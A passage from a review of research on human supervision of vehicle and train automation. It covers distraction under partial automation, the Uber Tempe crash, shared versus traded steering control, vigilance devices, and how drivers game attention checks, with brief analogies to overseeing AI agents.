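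Volvo dealers updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before both updates, group B between them and group C after them. The first update apparently kept the automatic steering active in more places, and the second made the warnings to hold the wheel more insistent. The percentages are the share of driving time people spent on other activities.

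| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours with Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

Groups A and B at first did side tasks less with Pilot Assist than in manual driving, but by the end they did them more. Group C was distracted for about a third of the time from the start. The change in groups A and B fits the idea that people relax as they come to trust a system, though group C seems to have needed very little time to do so.

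The evidence in the last column is thin. In the second half of the study, the ten people in group B used Pilot Assist for about 36 minutes in total on these roads. Their 24.7% amounts to nine minutes of distraction, nearly all of it eating, grooming and similar activities, so a few meals eaten while driving could explain much of the increase. The odds of distraction with Pilot Assist rose by a factor of 4.4 in group B, but the 95% confidence interval is 1.2 to 15.8. In group A the factor was 3.3, with an interval of 0.96 to 11.2, which includes no change. Compared with manual driving, the overall increase in distraction was statistically clear only for group B in the second half and group C in the first.

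The groups differed in more than their software. Trainers stressed the system's limitations to groups A and B but its benefits to group C, and the researchers recruited most or all of group C's drivers under a different rule about commuting. Group C also drove more than twice as many hours as either of the other groups. Any of these differences could explain the gap between the groups. Drivers also chose when to turn on Pilot Assist, so some may have turned it on because they wanted to eat. The study gives good reason to think that some drivers start doing other things within weeks, but it can't show how many do so or how much a given design contributes.

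Hands-free driving varied even more. In group A, the share of Pilot Assist time with both hands off the wheel rose from 0.5% to 6.2%, while group B almost never let go. All three groups drove hands-free much less than Tesla drivers in another study. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), a news item about an earlier analysis of group A, reports that drivers were 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel after a month as at the start. In the 2024 report, drivers were about 17 times as likely to do so compared with manual driving, and the rise over the month was about tenfold.

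A driver who is eating may still be watching the road. Reagan and colleagues did not test takeovers, but they cite a 2023 experiment by Schwarz and colleagues in which drivers using partial automation turned to other activities and then did not recover from an unexpected failure, even though the experimenters had told them to watch for one.

### A paid monitor in Tempe

Uber paid employees to watch its self-driving test vehicles. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these vehicles killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from vehicle data and a camera that faced the operator. Phone records showed that the operator was streaming a television programme.

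| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification switches repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object |
| 1.2 | The software identifies an emergency but holds back braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
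| 0.2 | The first alert sounds, and the car begins to slow gently |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions, so it never correctly predicted that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from causing violent braking. Uber relied on the operator to step in during that second, but the system gave her no alert. Uber's system also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking while it was driving.

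If an alert had sounded at the first detection, the operator would have had 5.6 seconds to respond, about twice the average takeover time in the experiments. The actual alert gave her 0.2 seconds. The failure was silent for nearly all of the approach, so only someone watching the road could have caught it.

She took about a second to steer after looking up, which is quick. Police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road. From 43 mph, it would have needed about 21 metres to stop, a distance it covered in 1.1 seconds at that speed. By this rough calculation, she might have been able to stop in time if she had looked up a little over two seconds before impact instead of one. That ignores the darkness and the time brakes take to reach full force, but the NTSB also concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

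The investigators ruled out fatigue, intoxication and inexperience in the operator. Uber's procedures clearly required her to keep her hands just above the wheel and a foot above the brake. But Uber had removed the second operator from each car, and it rarely reviewed video of its operators, though it could. The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak oversight and its lack of measures against automation complacency among the contributing factors. Uber later brought back the second operator and began monitoring attentiveness in real time. A single crash can't show how often paid monitors lose focus, but it does show that training and written rules are not enough by themselves. An employer that assigns staff to watch AI agents could easily make the same mistake if it records every session but reviews almost none of them.

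### When automation improves awareness

Automation doesn't always make people less attentive. Groups A and B in the Volvo study did less besides driving with Pilot Assist than without it during the first two weeks, perhaps because they didn't yet trust it. McDonnell and colleagues, cited by Reagan and colleagues, retested drivers after six weeks with partial automation and found a higher workload with the system on than in manual driving, which suggests that these drivers hadn't simply stopped paying attention.

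Van den Beukel and colleagues collect evidence on when automation helps. Motivation and instructions to watch their surroundings can both improve drivers' awareness. Drivers who know the technical limits of their system tend to put other activities aside when traffic gets heavier. People regain control much better when they correctly expect the automation to change what it is doing.

It is uncertain how long such effects last. A participant who knows an experimenter is watching has good reason to follow instructions for an hour, but the operator in Tempe looked away despite having instructions. Knowing a system's limits also helps most when it is easy to see that they have been reached, as when lane markings are missing. The overseer of an AI agent may have no comparable sign that a command is beyond the agent's abilities.

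Better displays can also help people monitor, though perhaps not intervene. Van den Beukel and colleagues compared three designs in a simulator: warning sounds alone, a status display behind the steering wheel, and lights that directed attention outside the car, combined with seat vibrations when the driver had to intervene. The lights helped drivers detect hazards and improved their situation awareness in some scenarios. But neither the status display nor the lights and vibrations helped drivers intervene better than warning sounds alone.

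## Continuous shared control

Shared control is meant to make a takeover unnecessary. If a car drifts towards a parked van, the driver is already holding the wheel and only has to turn it more firmly. Researchers have done much less to test whether people who keep steering also keep paying attention.

### How the guidance works

Three torques, or turning forces, act on the steering wheel in haptic shared control. One comes from the driver's hands, one from a motor, and one from the tyres, which tend to pull the wheel back to straight ahead. Griffiths and Gillespie, in *Shared Control Between Human and Machine*, set the motor's torque with a simple rule:

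guiding torque = K × (intended angle − actual angle)

The intended angle is where the automation would put the wheel, and K is the stiffness of the guidance. The automation chose this angle by aiming at a point on the centre line some distance ahead, roughly as a human driver does. The motor acts like a spring that pulls the wheel toward the intended angle. The driver feels no force from the motor when the wheel is at that angle, and more force the further the wheel is from it. The driver can tense their arms to override the motor or relax and let it steer.

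*Haptic shared control* (Abbink, Mulder and Boer, 2011) calls the strength of this connection the level of haptic authority. The driver steers manually when the level is zero, and steering is in effect fully automated when the level is so high that nobody can turn the wheel against the motor.

*The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues, 2020) used weak guidance with a stiffness of 5.96 newton-metres per radian (about 57 degrees) and stiff guidance with a stiffness of 18.46. If the automation steers toward a wheel angle of 45 degrees and the driver holds the wheel straight, the driver must resist 4.7 newton-metres with the weak guidance and 14.5 with the stiff. On a wheel 38 cm across, that is like holding up 2.5 kg or 7.8 kg at the rim.

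If the driver lets go instead, the wheel settles where the motor's torque balances the pull of the tyres, which was 1.98 newton-metres per radian in this simulator. The wheel reaches 75% of the intended angle with weak guidance and 90% with stiff guidance. This rough calculation ignores the wheel's inertia and the automation's continual updates to its target, but it shows that with weak guidance, the driver must help turn the wheel even when the guidance is right.

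Designers have to choose between guidance that steers well and guidance that a driver can easily overrule. Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter (2015) note that stronger torques generally improve lane keeping and workload more. But Zwaan, Petermeijer and colleagues (2018) report in *Adaptive steering wheel stiffness in driving with Haptic Shared Control* that high stiffness also makes drivers and automation push harder against each other on the wheel and lowers drivers' acceptance of the system. Abbink and colleagues found that none of the user studies with a fixed level of authority explained how the researchers had chosen it, and trial and error seemed to be the usual method. Two experiments on "shared control" may therefore have tested very different systems.

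### Guidance in ordinary driving

Griffiths and Gillespie had 11 people steer along a winding simulated road on a screen that stayed blank except for a one-second glimpse whenever they pressed a key. When automation guided the steering, their position varied 34% less around the centre line, and they asked for 29% fewer glimpses. But the automation had no information about the 30 obstacles on the centre line and pulled the car towards every one. People hit 6.0% of the obstacles with guidance and 1.7% without it.

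The pull of the wheel was probably enough to cause some of the extra collisions, even without people looking less, because collisions also rose from 0.6% to 2.8% in trials where the screen stayed on the whole time. The drop in glimpses is still a mixed result for an overseer. People could feel where the lane was through the wheel, so they needed to look less often, but they couldn't feel anything the automation had missed.

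*Sharing control with haptics* (Mulder, Abbink and Boer, 2012) studied lane keeping on a road with mild curves. According to de Winter and colleagues, drivers with haptic guidance stayed closer to the lane centre than either drivers steering manually or the guidance system steering alone. Abbink takes this as evidence that driver and automation together can outperform either alone. However, the guidance forces were fairly small, which put the system at a disadvantage without a driver. A system designed to steer by itself would have been harder to beat.

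### When the automation fails

In the experiment that supporters of shared control cite most often, Flemisch and colleagues (2008) simulated a sensor failure just before a curve, which returned the car to manual control without warning. According to de Winter and colleagues, every participant who had been driving with automation went off the road, while those with haptic guidance stayed in their lane. The guided drivers were already steering, and they could presumably feel the guiding torque disappear. They may also have been more attentive, but the result isn't clear evidence of that, because having their hands on the wheel was an advantage in itself.

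Bhardwaj and colleagues tested drivers who had almost no time to respond. Forty-eight people drove a simulator at a fixed 60 km/h. Occasionally, a pedestrian, deer or vehicle entered the lane and stopped about one second ahead, and the automation swerved around it. In one group, the steering wheel had no effect on the car during the swerve. The other two groups shared control with the automation, one with stiff guidance and one with weak guidance.

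The experimenters told everyone that the automation would always help. In the main trials, it handled eight obstacles correctly and then failed. For half of each group it ignored an obstacle, and for the other half it swerved into the oncoming lane when there was nothing to avoid.

| Who steered during the swerve | Collisions when automation worked | Collisions when it did nothing | Collisions when it swerved wrongly |
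|---|---|---|---|
| Automation alone | 0 of 128 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Driver with stiff guidance | 6 of 128 | 4 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Driver with weak guidance | 29 of 128 | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

Drivers with weak guidance did worst when the automation was right and best when it was wrong. Startled drivers tend to fight a wheel that moves by itself, and weak guidance let them overpower it. When the automation swerved wrongly, drivers with stiff guidance had their hands on the wheel and reported that they recognised the failure but couldn't overpower the motor in time. They did barely better than drivers whose wheels had no effect. When the automation did nothing, the differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance.

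A second experiment, *Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020), compared shared and traded control directly. Eleven people steered a simulated military vehicle at 36 km/h past ten obstacles per run. The driver could not see two of the obstacles, and the automation could not detect another two. Under shared control, driver and automation steered together throughout. In one form of traded control, "autopilot", the automation steered until the driver pressed a button to take over. In the other, "active safety", the driver steered and the automation took over if it predicted a collision.

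| Scheme | Hits when both could detect the obstacle | Hits when only the automation could | Hits when only the driver could | All hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared control | 1 of 198 | 3 of 66 | 2 of 66 | 1.8% |
| Autopilot | 5 of 198 | 4 of 66 | 1 of 66 | 3.0% |
| Active safety | 3 of 198 | 19 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 6.7% |

Shared control had the fewest collisions, but the overall difference between the schemes could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40). The only clear difference is the 19 collisions under active safety. Drivers often wouldn't let go of the wheel when the automation swerved around something they couldn't see. Shared control also led people to start avoiding obstacles earlier than autopilot did, but only by about 0.9 metres, or less than a tenth of a second.

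People using the autopilot caught 65 of the automation's 66 failures, but they knew that the automation would miss two obstacles in every 90-second run, so they had good reason to watch closely. The experiment therefore shows that traded control can work when failures are frequent and expected. It provides little evidence about systems that rarely fail, so its conflict with Flemisch's result may be only apparent.

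### Easing the driver back in

Shared control can also follow a period in which the car drives itself. Van Dintel (2019), in *Highly Automated Driving*, had 30 people do another task while a simulated car drove at 100 km/h, then gave them five or seven seconds to take over. In one condition they got full control at once, and in the other the motor kept guiding the wheel after they took hold of it.

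The guided drivers steered more steadily but left less room between the car and the obstacle. They also fought the wheel more in the urgent takeovers. This may be partly because the guidance planned every lane change to last four seconds. A driver who takes two seconds to respond to a five-second warning has only three left, and so must turn more sharply than the guidance planned. In the summary of the published version in *SAE Level-3 Automation*, van Dintel, Petermeijer and colleagues (2021) report that shared control improved safety. Steadier steering does matter, but the smaller clearance makes that conclusion hard to accept without qualification.

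Who starts the handover also matters. *Transitions Between Highly Automated and Longitudinally Assisted Driving* (Maggi, Romano and Carsten, 2020) tested 16 drivers with guidance that returned steering control in steps. Drivers who had started the handover themselves pushed harder against strong guidance than those whom the car had asked to take over. Maggi and colleagues concluded that the automation should keep more authority when it requests the handover, but that limiting the driver's authority hurts performance and comfort when the driver requests the handover.

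That seems a sensible rule for oversight, because a person who interrupts the automation unprompted may have seen a problem that it missed. But the drivers in this experiment took over because they had finished a set number of searches on a laptop, so the study can't show how people behave when they intervene to correct a fault.

### The case for sharing and the case for trading

The 2022 paper by de Winter and colleagues grew out of classroom debates its three authors held over ten years. David Abbink argues for haptic shared control in cars, Joost de Winter argues for traded control, and Sebastiaan Petermeijer tries to reconcile them.

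Abbink mainly argues that the well-known problems of automation come from trading control. A driver who steers all the time can feel the automation's limits, has a steadier workload and can respond by reflex. He cites Flemisch's experiment as an example. De Winter replies that the experiment combined a complete sensor failure, the worst possible moment and drivers who misunderstood the system, which will rarely happen together on a real road. He adds that investigators examine serious crashes, so engineers can remove the causes. De Winter may be right about total risk, but his reply doesn't help a driver who faces that rare combination.

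Abbink compares guided steering to riding a horse, where horse and rider learn about each other through forces. De Winter points out that riding takes considerable skill and injures a lot of people, and that the comparison doesn't help engineers decide what to build. His more practical objection is that drivers can't tell whether the system is on when the guiding force is too faint to feel, which can happen when they follow the automation's path closely. This follows from the formula, which gives no torque when the two angles match. Volvo's Pilot Assist, which de Winter counts as haptic shared control, needs status lights and warnings for this reason.

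De Winter also considers the performance gains too small to matter. In a simulator study by Melman and colleagues (2017), drivers on a narrow road were an average of 8.7 cm from the lane centre without guidance and 7.4 cm with it. In one car-following experiment, an accelerator pedal that pushed back made people slightly worse at keeping a constant gap. Machines can also do both tasks better than people, so if precision were the goal, no driver would be needed. Abbink's earlier work offers a reply, which is that shared control is mainly meant to let people catch the automation's errors. On that view, the small gains in lane keeping are not an objection to shared control, but much of the research that measured them is irrelevant to its main purpose.

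People may also take more risks when they have guidance. Melman's drivers averaged 113.3 km/h with it and 105.7 km/h without it, which gives the car about 15% more energy in a crash. Abbink accepts that this happens but thinks designers can prevent it. Melman's study did so by weakening the guidance above a certain speed. De Winter replies that a device that prevents speeding would be a more direct solution, and that this would be traded control.

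The two also disagree about conflicts over steering, such as when the automation starts to overtake and the driver wants to stay in the lane. Abbink suggests that the automation can learn from the driver's corrections and adjust its path. De Winter doubts that it will ever predict drivers' intentions perfectly. He cites a survey in which people trusted lane-keeping assistance less than adaptive cruise control, partly because lane-keeping assistance was uncomfortable, and points out that drivers get no benefit from guidance they switch off.

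Petermeijer and colleagues (2022) tested this on a track, using the same steering algorithm for shared and traded control. The car's planned path went uncomfortably close to a parked car. With traded control, the automation switched off when drivers took over. With shared control, it stayed on and drivers could steer further away, but they felt it push back. They still preferred shared control. The test covered only one kind of manoeuvre, but it shows that a counter-force can be less annoying than having the system switch off.

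Abbink expects people who keep steering to retain their steering skill. De Winter cites motor learning research which found that physically guiding someone's movements doesn't help them learn and may hinder them. He adds that switching between a guided wheel and an ordinary one could be worse for skill than traded control. Neither has long-term evidence from drivers.

Their disagreement is partly about who should be responsible. Abbink would accept traded control once carmakers take responsibility for what happens while the automation is on. Until then, he thinks it is wrong to blame drivers for failures that the design left them unprepared for. De Winter replies that human error causes most of the world's 1.35 million road deaths a year, so we have a moral duty to automate wherever possible. Petermeijer rejects this use of the statistic because the law makes drivers responsible for controlling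 the car, so crashes will count as human error whenever the vehicle works as designed.

Finally, Abbink wants to leave emergency systems out of the debate, because automatic emergency braking acts only at the last moment and nobody drives towards a queue of traffic relying on it to stop. De Winter accuses him of removing the best counterexample. De Winter has a point if the question is how to prevent crashes, but Abbink has one if the question is how to keep drivers attentive, because a system that acts so rarely gives them little reason to stop watching.

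### Testing the 1,000 emergencies

De Winter uses the emergency steering experiment to estimate what shared control would cost. Suppose the automation acts correctly in 990 out of 1,000 emergencies and harmfully in the other ten. The collision rates from the simulator then give:

Automation alone: 990 × 0/128 + 10 × 8/8 = 10 collisions

Stiff guidance: 990 × 6/128 + 10 × 7/8 ≈ 55 collisions

Weak guidance: 990 × 29/128 + 10 × 3/8 ≈ 228 collisions

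Nearly all the collisions under shared control happen when the automation is right and the driver resists it or doesn't help enough. Weak guidance prevents about six of the ten collisions that harmful actions would cause, but adds 224 in other cases. De Winter says that automation alone would still do better if it were harmful in 25% of cases. That is true, but by a small margin, with 250 collisions against 254 and 264 for the other two options.

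The calculation treats harmful actions as a share of emergencies, but in the experiment the automation swerved wrongly on an empty stretch of road, with no emergency. Real emergencies are rare, while a faulty system could swerve at any moment of ordinary driving. The relevant figure is the number of false swerves per real emergency, which can't be worked out from 99% reliability in emergencies.

With the same collision rates, automation alone does best as long as there are fewer than about 36 false swerves per 100 real emergencies. If each of 100 drivers met one real emergency and one false swerve in ten years, there would be 100 collisions with automation alone, about 92 with stiff guidance and about 60 with weak guidance. A system could therefore behave correctly for all but a few seconds of those ten years and still lead to more collisions than guidance would. De Winter's conclusion depends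 on how often such systems swerve for no reason, which the experiment didn't measure.

With "automation alone," drivers could not affect the car during a swerve, so all eight were bound to crash when it swerved the wrong way. The calculation therefore compares shared control with no human involvement, not with a person who watches and can take over. It supports keeping people out of the last second before a collision, when they have less than the 2.7 seconds an average takeover takes. It can't show whether watching or steering better prepares people for failures that unfold more slowly.

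The figures for harmful swerves are also very uncertain. Only eight people in each group experienced one, and three collisions out of eight is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 76%. This uncertainty hardly affects the totals if harmful swerves are rare, but it could change them a lot if they are common. The drivers also couldn't brake, and the totals count hitting a deer and swerving into oncoming traffic as equally bad.

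### Making small corrections easy

Some of the benefit of shared control may come from how little effort a correction takes. Mok, Johns and colleagues tested this with a simulated car that occasionally weaved within its lane. They told ten people that they could press a button to switch off the automation, and five of them intervened. They told another ten that they could also grab the wheel, correct the car and let go, and the automation would then resume. Nine of the people in this second group intervened.

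Grabbing the wheel gave the driver full control until they released it, so this was a quick form of traded control. The result suggests that designers can get people to intervene more by making it easy to give control back, even without guiding torque. An AI agent that continued smoothly after a small edit might get more corrections for the same reason. However, the weaving was easy to notice and uncomfortable rather than dangerous, and making corrections convenient won't help if the person has stopped watching.

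Several production cars have a similar feature, cooperative steering, which lets the driver adjust the car's position in the lane without switching off the automation. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports an online survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used partial automation. Ford's and Nissan's systems stayed on when the driver steered within the lane, while General Motors' and Tesla's stopped steering.

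The owners watched videos filmed from the driver's seat and said what they would do. In one, the car overtook a pickup whose trailer was right against the lane line. In another, the pickup and trailer had been weaving in and out of their lane.

| Situation | Owners of cooperative systems, compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Clear road | 36% more likely to say they would steer to one side; similar answers about hands |
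| Trailer close to the lane line | 26% more likely to say they would steer to one side; 40% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel |
| Trailer that had been weaving | 29% more likely to say they would steer to one side; 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel |

These percentages compare the two groups, so they don't show how many owners would drive hands-free past the trailer. They are also based on what people said they would do while watching a video, knowing that someone was asking about their driving. A bored owner at the end of a long drive may act differently. Ford and Tesla owners may also differ in other ways, such as how cautious they are. Different hands-on rules are a less likely explanation, because each group included one system that allowed hands-free driving and one that didn't.

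Most owners thought their system stayed on when they steered, even if it didn't. If the design affects their behaviour, it probably does so through habit rather than knowledge of the system. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that drivers become reluctant to steer if they have to reactivate the automation every time. Mok and colleagues gave the same explanation for the drivers who put up with weaving.

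### Where each kind of control fits

Petermeijer thinks Abbink and de Winter disagree mainly because they have different roads in mind. On a simple, well-structured road such as a motorway, the automation can often detect in advance that it will reach its limits, which gives the driver plenty of time to take over. Traded control then works well, provided the car can also bring itself to safety. One example is a Mercedes system that drove only on certain motorway sections, at up to 60 km/h, and could give the driver ten seconds' notice to take over.

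In more complex traffic, nobody can predict how much warning the driver will get. Petermeijer prefers shared control there because the driver can correct an error as it happens. For urban driving, he would also accept traded control if drivers always kept their hands near the wheel. In the most complex places, such as crowded city centres, he expects even shared control to become unsuitable, so the human would drive manually. As automation improved, traded control would gradually become the best choice on more roads.

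De Winter and colleagues present this as a hypothesis. Most of the supporting experiments tested a single type of road, so they can't show where one kind of control becomes better than the other. The proposal also doesn't quite fit the emergency experiment, in which the automation had almost no time and still did best alone when it was right. Petermeijer's explanation for emergency braking is that the decision is simple, because a crash is about to happen and braking hard is clearly the best response. Emergency steering is more complex because the car could swerve into something worse, so complexity depends on the decision as well as the road.

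Petermeijer also admits that there is little evidence for the main psychological claim behind shared control, that physical involvement keeps drivers mentally involved. He thinks long use could produce a driver who is "hands-on" but "mind-off". In 2011, Abbink and colleagues had likewise found plenty of evidence for short-term benefits, such as more accurate driving, but little on overreliance, trust or loss of skill over time. A convincing test would give people the same steering algorithm in shared and traded form, let them use it for weeks, and then produce one failure they had not been told to expect.

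The Volvo study in Boston hints at what such a test might find, since the cars had Pilot Assist. Group B's drivers turned to other activities while almost always keeping a hand on the wheel. The evidence is thin, and a driver can rest a hand on the wheel without really steering, but it shows that people can hold the wheel while doing something else.

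## Periodic required inputs and how people game them

Designers require periodic inputs to catch overseers who have stopped watching. Railways did this long before carmakers, and researchers had identified the method's main weakness by the 1970s.

### Vigilance devices in trains

A train driver has to hold down a traditional dead man's handle, or the train brakes. But a driver who collapses on top of the handle keeps it down, and so does any heavy enough object. Peter, Fuchs and colleagues (1983), in *The SIFA Train Function Safety Circuit*, describe how West Germany's railway dealt with this. Its device, the SIFA, had a pedal and several buttons, and the driver had to hold one of them down and regularly release it for a moment. After 30 seconds without a release, a lamp lit up, at 32.5 seconds a horn sounded, and at 35 seconds the train made an emergency stop. Letting go for more than five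 seconds also stopped the train.

The SIFA shows that a driver is present and can move a foot, but Peter and colleagues doubted that it shows much more. They interviewed about 50 drivers, who said that working the pedal became instinctive within days and "second nature" within months. Some described drivers who had their eyes closed, or were snoring, and still released the pedal a few times before the horn sounded. Most drivers settled into a rhythm of one release every 10 to 20 seconds, so they rarely saw the lamp.

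Emergency stops were extremely rare in service. According to the drivers, most happened during slow driving and shunting, when they had more to do and it was harder to attend to the pedal. The device was therefore more likely to stop a train because the driver was busy than because the driver was drowsy on a long night run, so the rarity of stops did not prove that drivers were alert.

To study drowsiness, Peter and colleagues recorded people's brain activity as they operated a SIFA pedal in a dark, silent chamber. In one recording, brain activity sank to levels typical of light sleep, yet the person kept releasing the pedal at intervals well under 20 seconds and never set off a warning. A short burst of arousal accompanied each release, and the person drifted off again within seconds.

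Peter and colleagues thought that someone in this state would be extremely unlikely to respond properly to anything unexpected, but they didn't test this. They also published sample recordings rather than averages, and people doze more easily in a dark room with their eyes closed than in a driver's cab. Their earlier tests in cars are more convincing. On monotonous roads at night, people with no SIFA training kept working a simulated device while their driving became markedly worse. In an earlier report from the same group, *Neurophysiological Vigilance Indicators and Operational Analysis of a Train Vigilance Monitoring Device*, Fruhstorfer, Langanke and colleagues (1977) also studied drivers on an electric locomotive and concluded that the drivers' rhythm let them operate the device correctly at low vigilance.

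Two freight trains collided in New South Wales in 1997. The locomotives had a device that a crew member had to acknowledge every 60 seconds by pressing a button. The crew passed signals at danger and kept pressing the button until a collision was inevitable. Haworth, Regan and Larsson (2000), in *The effectiveness of driver vigilance control systems on locomotives*, reviewed the device used on similar locomotives and concluded that people could operate it largely without conscious attention. They recommended improvements that they expected to make a similar accident less likely but not to rule it out.

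Perhaps none of these drivers were cheating. Anyone who repeats a simple action thousands of times will probably start doing it without thinking, and the action is then weak evidence of what they are paying attention to.

### From a reminder to a lockout

Cars with partial automation usually start with a mild reminder and make it more insistent if the driver doesn't respond. Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) explain the reasoning in *Finding windows of opportunity*. A loud alarm at the start would annoy people and might startle them into swerving or braking hard. But an icon on a screen is useless if the driver is looking elsewhere, so later stages add sound or vibration. Some drivers ignore those too, so some cars then slow down while still steering to stay in their lane. Finally, a lockout may prevent the driver from turning the automation back on for a while.

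The Tesla Model 3 in their study had four stages.

| Stage | What the driver sees and hears | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small grey icon of hands on a wheel, a message to turn the wheel slightly, flashing blue light | Carries on |
| 2 | Icon turns red, light flashes faster, one short burst of sound | Carries on |
| 3 | Two short bursts of sound | Carries on |
| 4 | Large red icon, continuous sound, notice that automatic steering is unavailable for the rest of the drive | Slows down and locks the driver out |

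The first stage lasted up to about 15 seconds and the second up to about 10. The car could also skip stages, and three times it went straight from the first to the fourth.

This design gives drivers a reason to avoid the later stages but not the first. In an earlier survey by Mueller and colleagues, many regular users found reminders only mildly annoying but strongly disliked lockouts. The researchers therefore suspected that drivers would learn how long they could ignore the road before the car's warnings escalated. If so, first-stage alerts should become more common over time and escalated alerts rarer.

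### A month with Autopilot

Mueller and colleagues tested this with 14 people who had never used partial automation. Each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 with Autopilot for a month, after a training session of about 90 minutes. Together they drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 alerts, or about one every three miles. About 98% of the alerts ended at the first stage.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
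|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-stage alerts per 1,000 miles | 262 | 284 | 328 | 331 |
| Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts (total) | 9 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The first two rows are estimates from a statistical model that accounts for differences between drivers. Between the first and last weeks, the rate of first-stage alerts rose by 26%, with a 95% confidence interval of 15% to 38%. The rate of escalated alerts fell by 64%, but there were only 72 of them, and the 95% confidence interval is 23% to 83%.

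Analysts also watched video of each alert and the ten seconds before and after it. Around first-stage alerts, the share of time drivers had both hands off the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in week 4 than in week 1. The share of time they spent looking away from the road, at places other than the car's display, rose by 9 points, as did the share they spent on activities unrelated to driving.

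Drivers consistently took a little under three seconds to put a hand back on the wheel after an alert, and didn't get any quicker over time. But when they took both hands off again, they did so about a second earlier in week 4 than in week 1.

The alerts reminding drivers to pay attention briefly drew their eyes away from the road. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time before a first-stage alert but only 56% during it, because they looked at the display instead. Afterwards the figure rose to 74%.

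### Alerts with a hand on the wheel

The cars detected whether drivers were holding the wheel by measuring the torque their hands applied to it, so a hand that rested on the wheel without moving it didn't count. In 52% of first-stage alerts with usable video, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel before the alert, and many of these drivers were following the rule as they understood it.

The share of alerts that began with a hand on the wheel fell from 80% in the first week to 43% in the last. Combining these shares with the alert rates suggests that, roughly, alerts with a hand on the wheel fell from about 210 to 142 per 1,000 miles, while alerts with both hands off more than tripled, from about 52 to 189. Total alerts rose by only a quarter. The size of the increase in hands-off alerts is uncertain because the calculation mixes modelled rates with raw percentages, and a few drivers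 received a large share of the alerts.

Drivers may have learned from the reminders that holding the wheel was pointless. If a light grip sets off the same reminder as no grip, a driver may as well let go and respond when the icon appears. But the study didn't ask drivers why they let go, and growing trust in Autopilot could also have led them to do it.

Drivers could also clear alerts without steering. They ended 14% of alerts by turning a scroll wheel on the steering wheel, which the system accepted as a sign of engagement. In another 3%, they moved the steering wheel with another body part, such as a knee. A torque sensor can't distinguish a knee from a hand, and some drivers outside this study have defeated the check completely by using objects to produce the required force. Drivers in this study mostly didn't need to do that, because a small nudge was enough.

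### The drivers who were locked out

Mueller and colleagues had expected few lockouts, if any, but there were 16. One driver had 12, another had two, and two others had one each. Three of the four tried to turn Autopilot back on afterwards, in two cases only two seconds after the lockout. They may not have seen or understood the notice, or they may have hoped it wouldn't apply.

Drivers who ignored every stage often had a hand on the wheel already, as in eight of the nine lockouts for which the video showed the driver's hands at the start. Some of these drivers may have overlooked a silent icon and believed they were complying. Others were probably distracted while resting a hand on the wheel. Distraction does seem to matter, because drivers spent about 49% of their time on other activities before alerts that escalated, compared with 26% before alerts that didn't. However, most lockouts had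 no usable video of where the driver was looking, so the study can't show how many of these drivers were watching the road.

Lockouts became rarer over the month, and Mueller and colleagues regard them as an effective deterrent. Most of the evidence comes from one person. The study also had no comparison group that used Autopilot without lockouts, so lockouts may have declined partly because people learned which nudges the sensor would register.

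The study has other limits. The video analysis covered only the moments around alerts, so the 33-point rise in hands-off time doesn't apply to whole journeys. The drivers were also getting used to an unfamiliar car, and 12 of the 14 were men. These limits don't make it likely that the drivers became more attentive, but the study can't show how much less attentive they became or whether their risk of crashing rose.

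### How a driver can satisfy a timer

Suppose a car shows a reminder after 30 seconds without an input and escalates to an alarm after another 15. A driver who knows this can avoid the alarm by nudging the wheel about once every 45 seconds, or 80 times an hour. The car's records would contain many reminders but no escalations. A driver who nudged the wheel every 29 seconds wouldn't even trigger the reminder.

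Suppose also that the driver looks at the road for two seconds with each nudge and at a film the rest of the time. A hazard appears at a random moment, and the driver has to notice it within five seconds. They will do so if it appears while they are looking or less than five seconds before they next look up. If the interval between nudges is at least seven seconds:

share of hazards noticed in time = (length of look + time available) / interval between nudges

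With a 45-second interval, this is (2 + 5) / 45, or about 16%.

| Interval between nudges | Nudges per hour | Hazards noticed in time |
|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | 80 | 16% |
| 15 seconds | 240 | 47% |
| 7 seconds | 514 | 100% |

A shorter timer makes the driver look more often, but noticing every hazard takes more than 500 nudges an hour, which few people would put up with. The calculation also assumes that drivers look up whenever they nudge the wheel. If they learn to nudge it without looking, as train drivers learned to work a pedal while half asleep, even the seven-second timer is useless.

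Drivers in the Tesla study were nowhere near this extreme. At 60 mph, a driver who waited 45 seconds for each reminder would get about 1,330 per 1,000 miles, four times the study's rate in week 4. Autopilot's timing also varied with the road and the driver's behaviour, which makes it harder to learn. Still, Mueller and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which people developed an internal timer for the first reminder after fairly brief experience.

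### Can stricter checks teach better habits?

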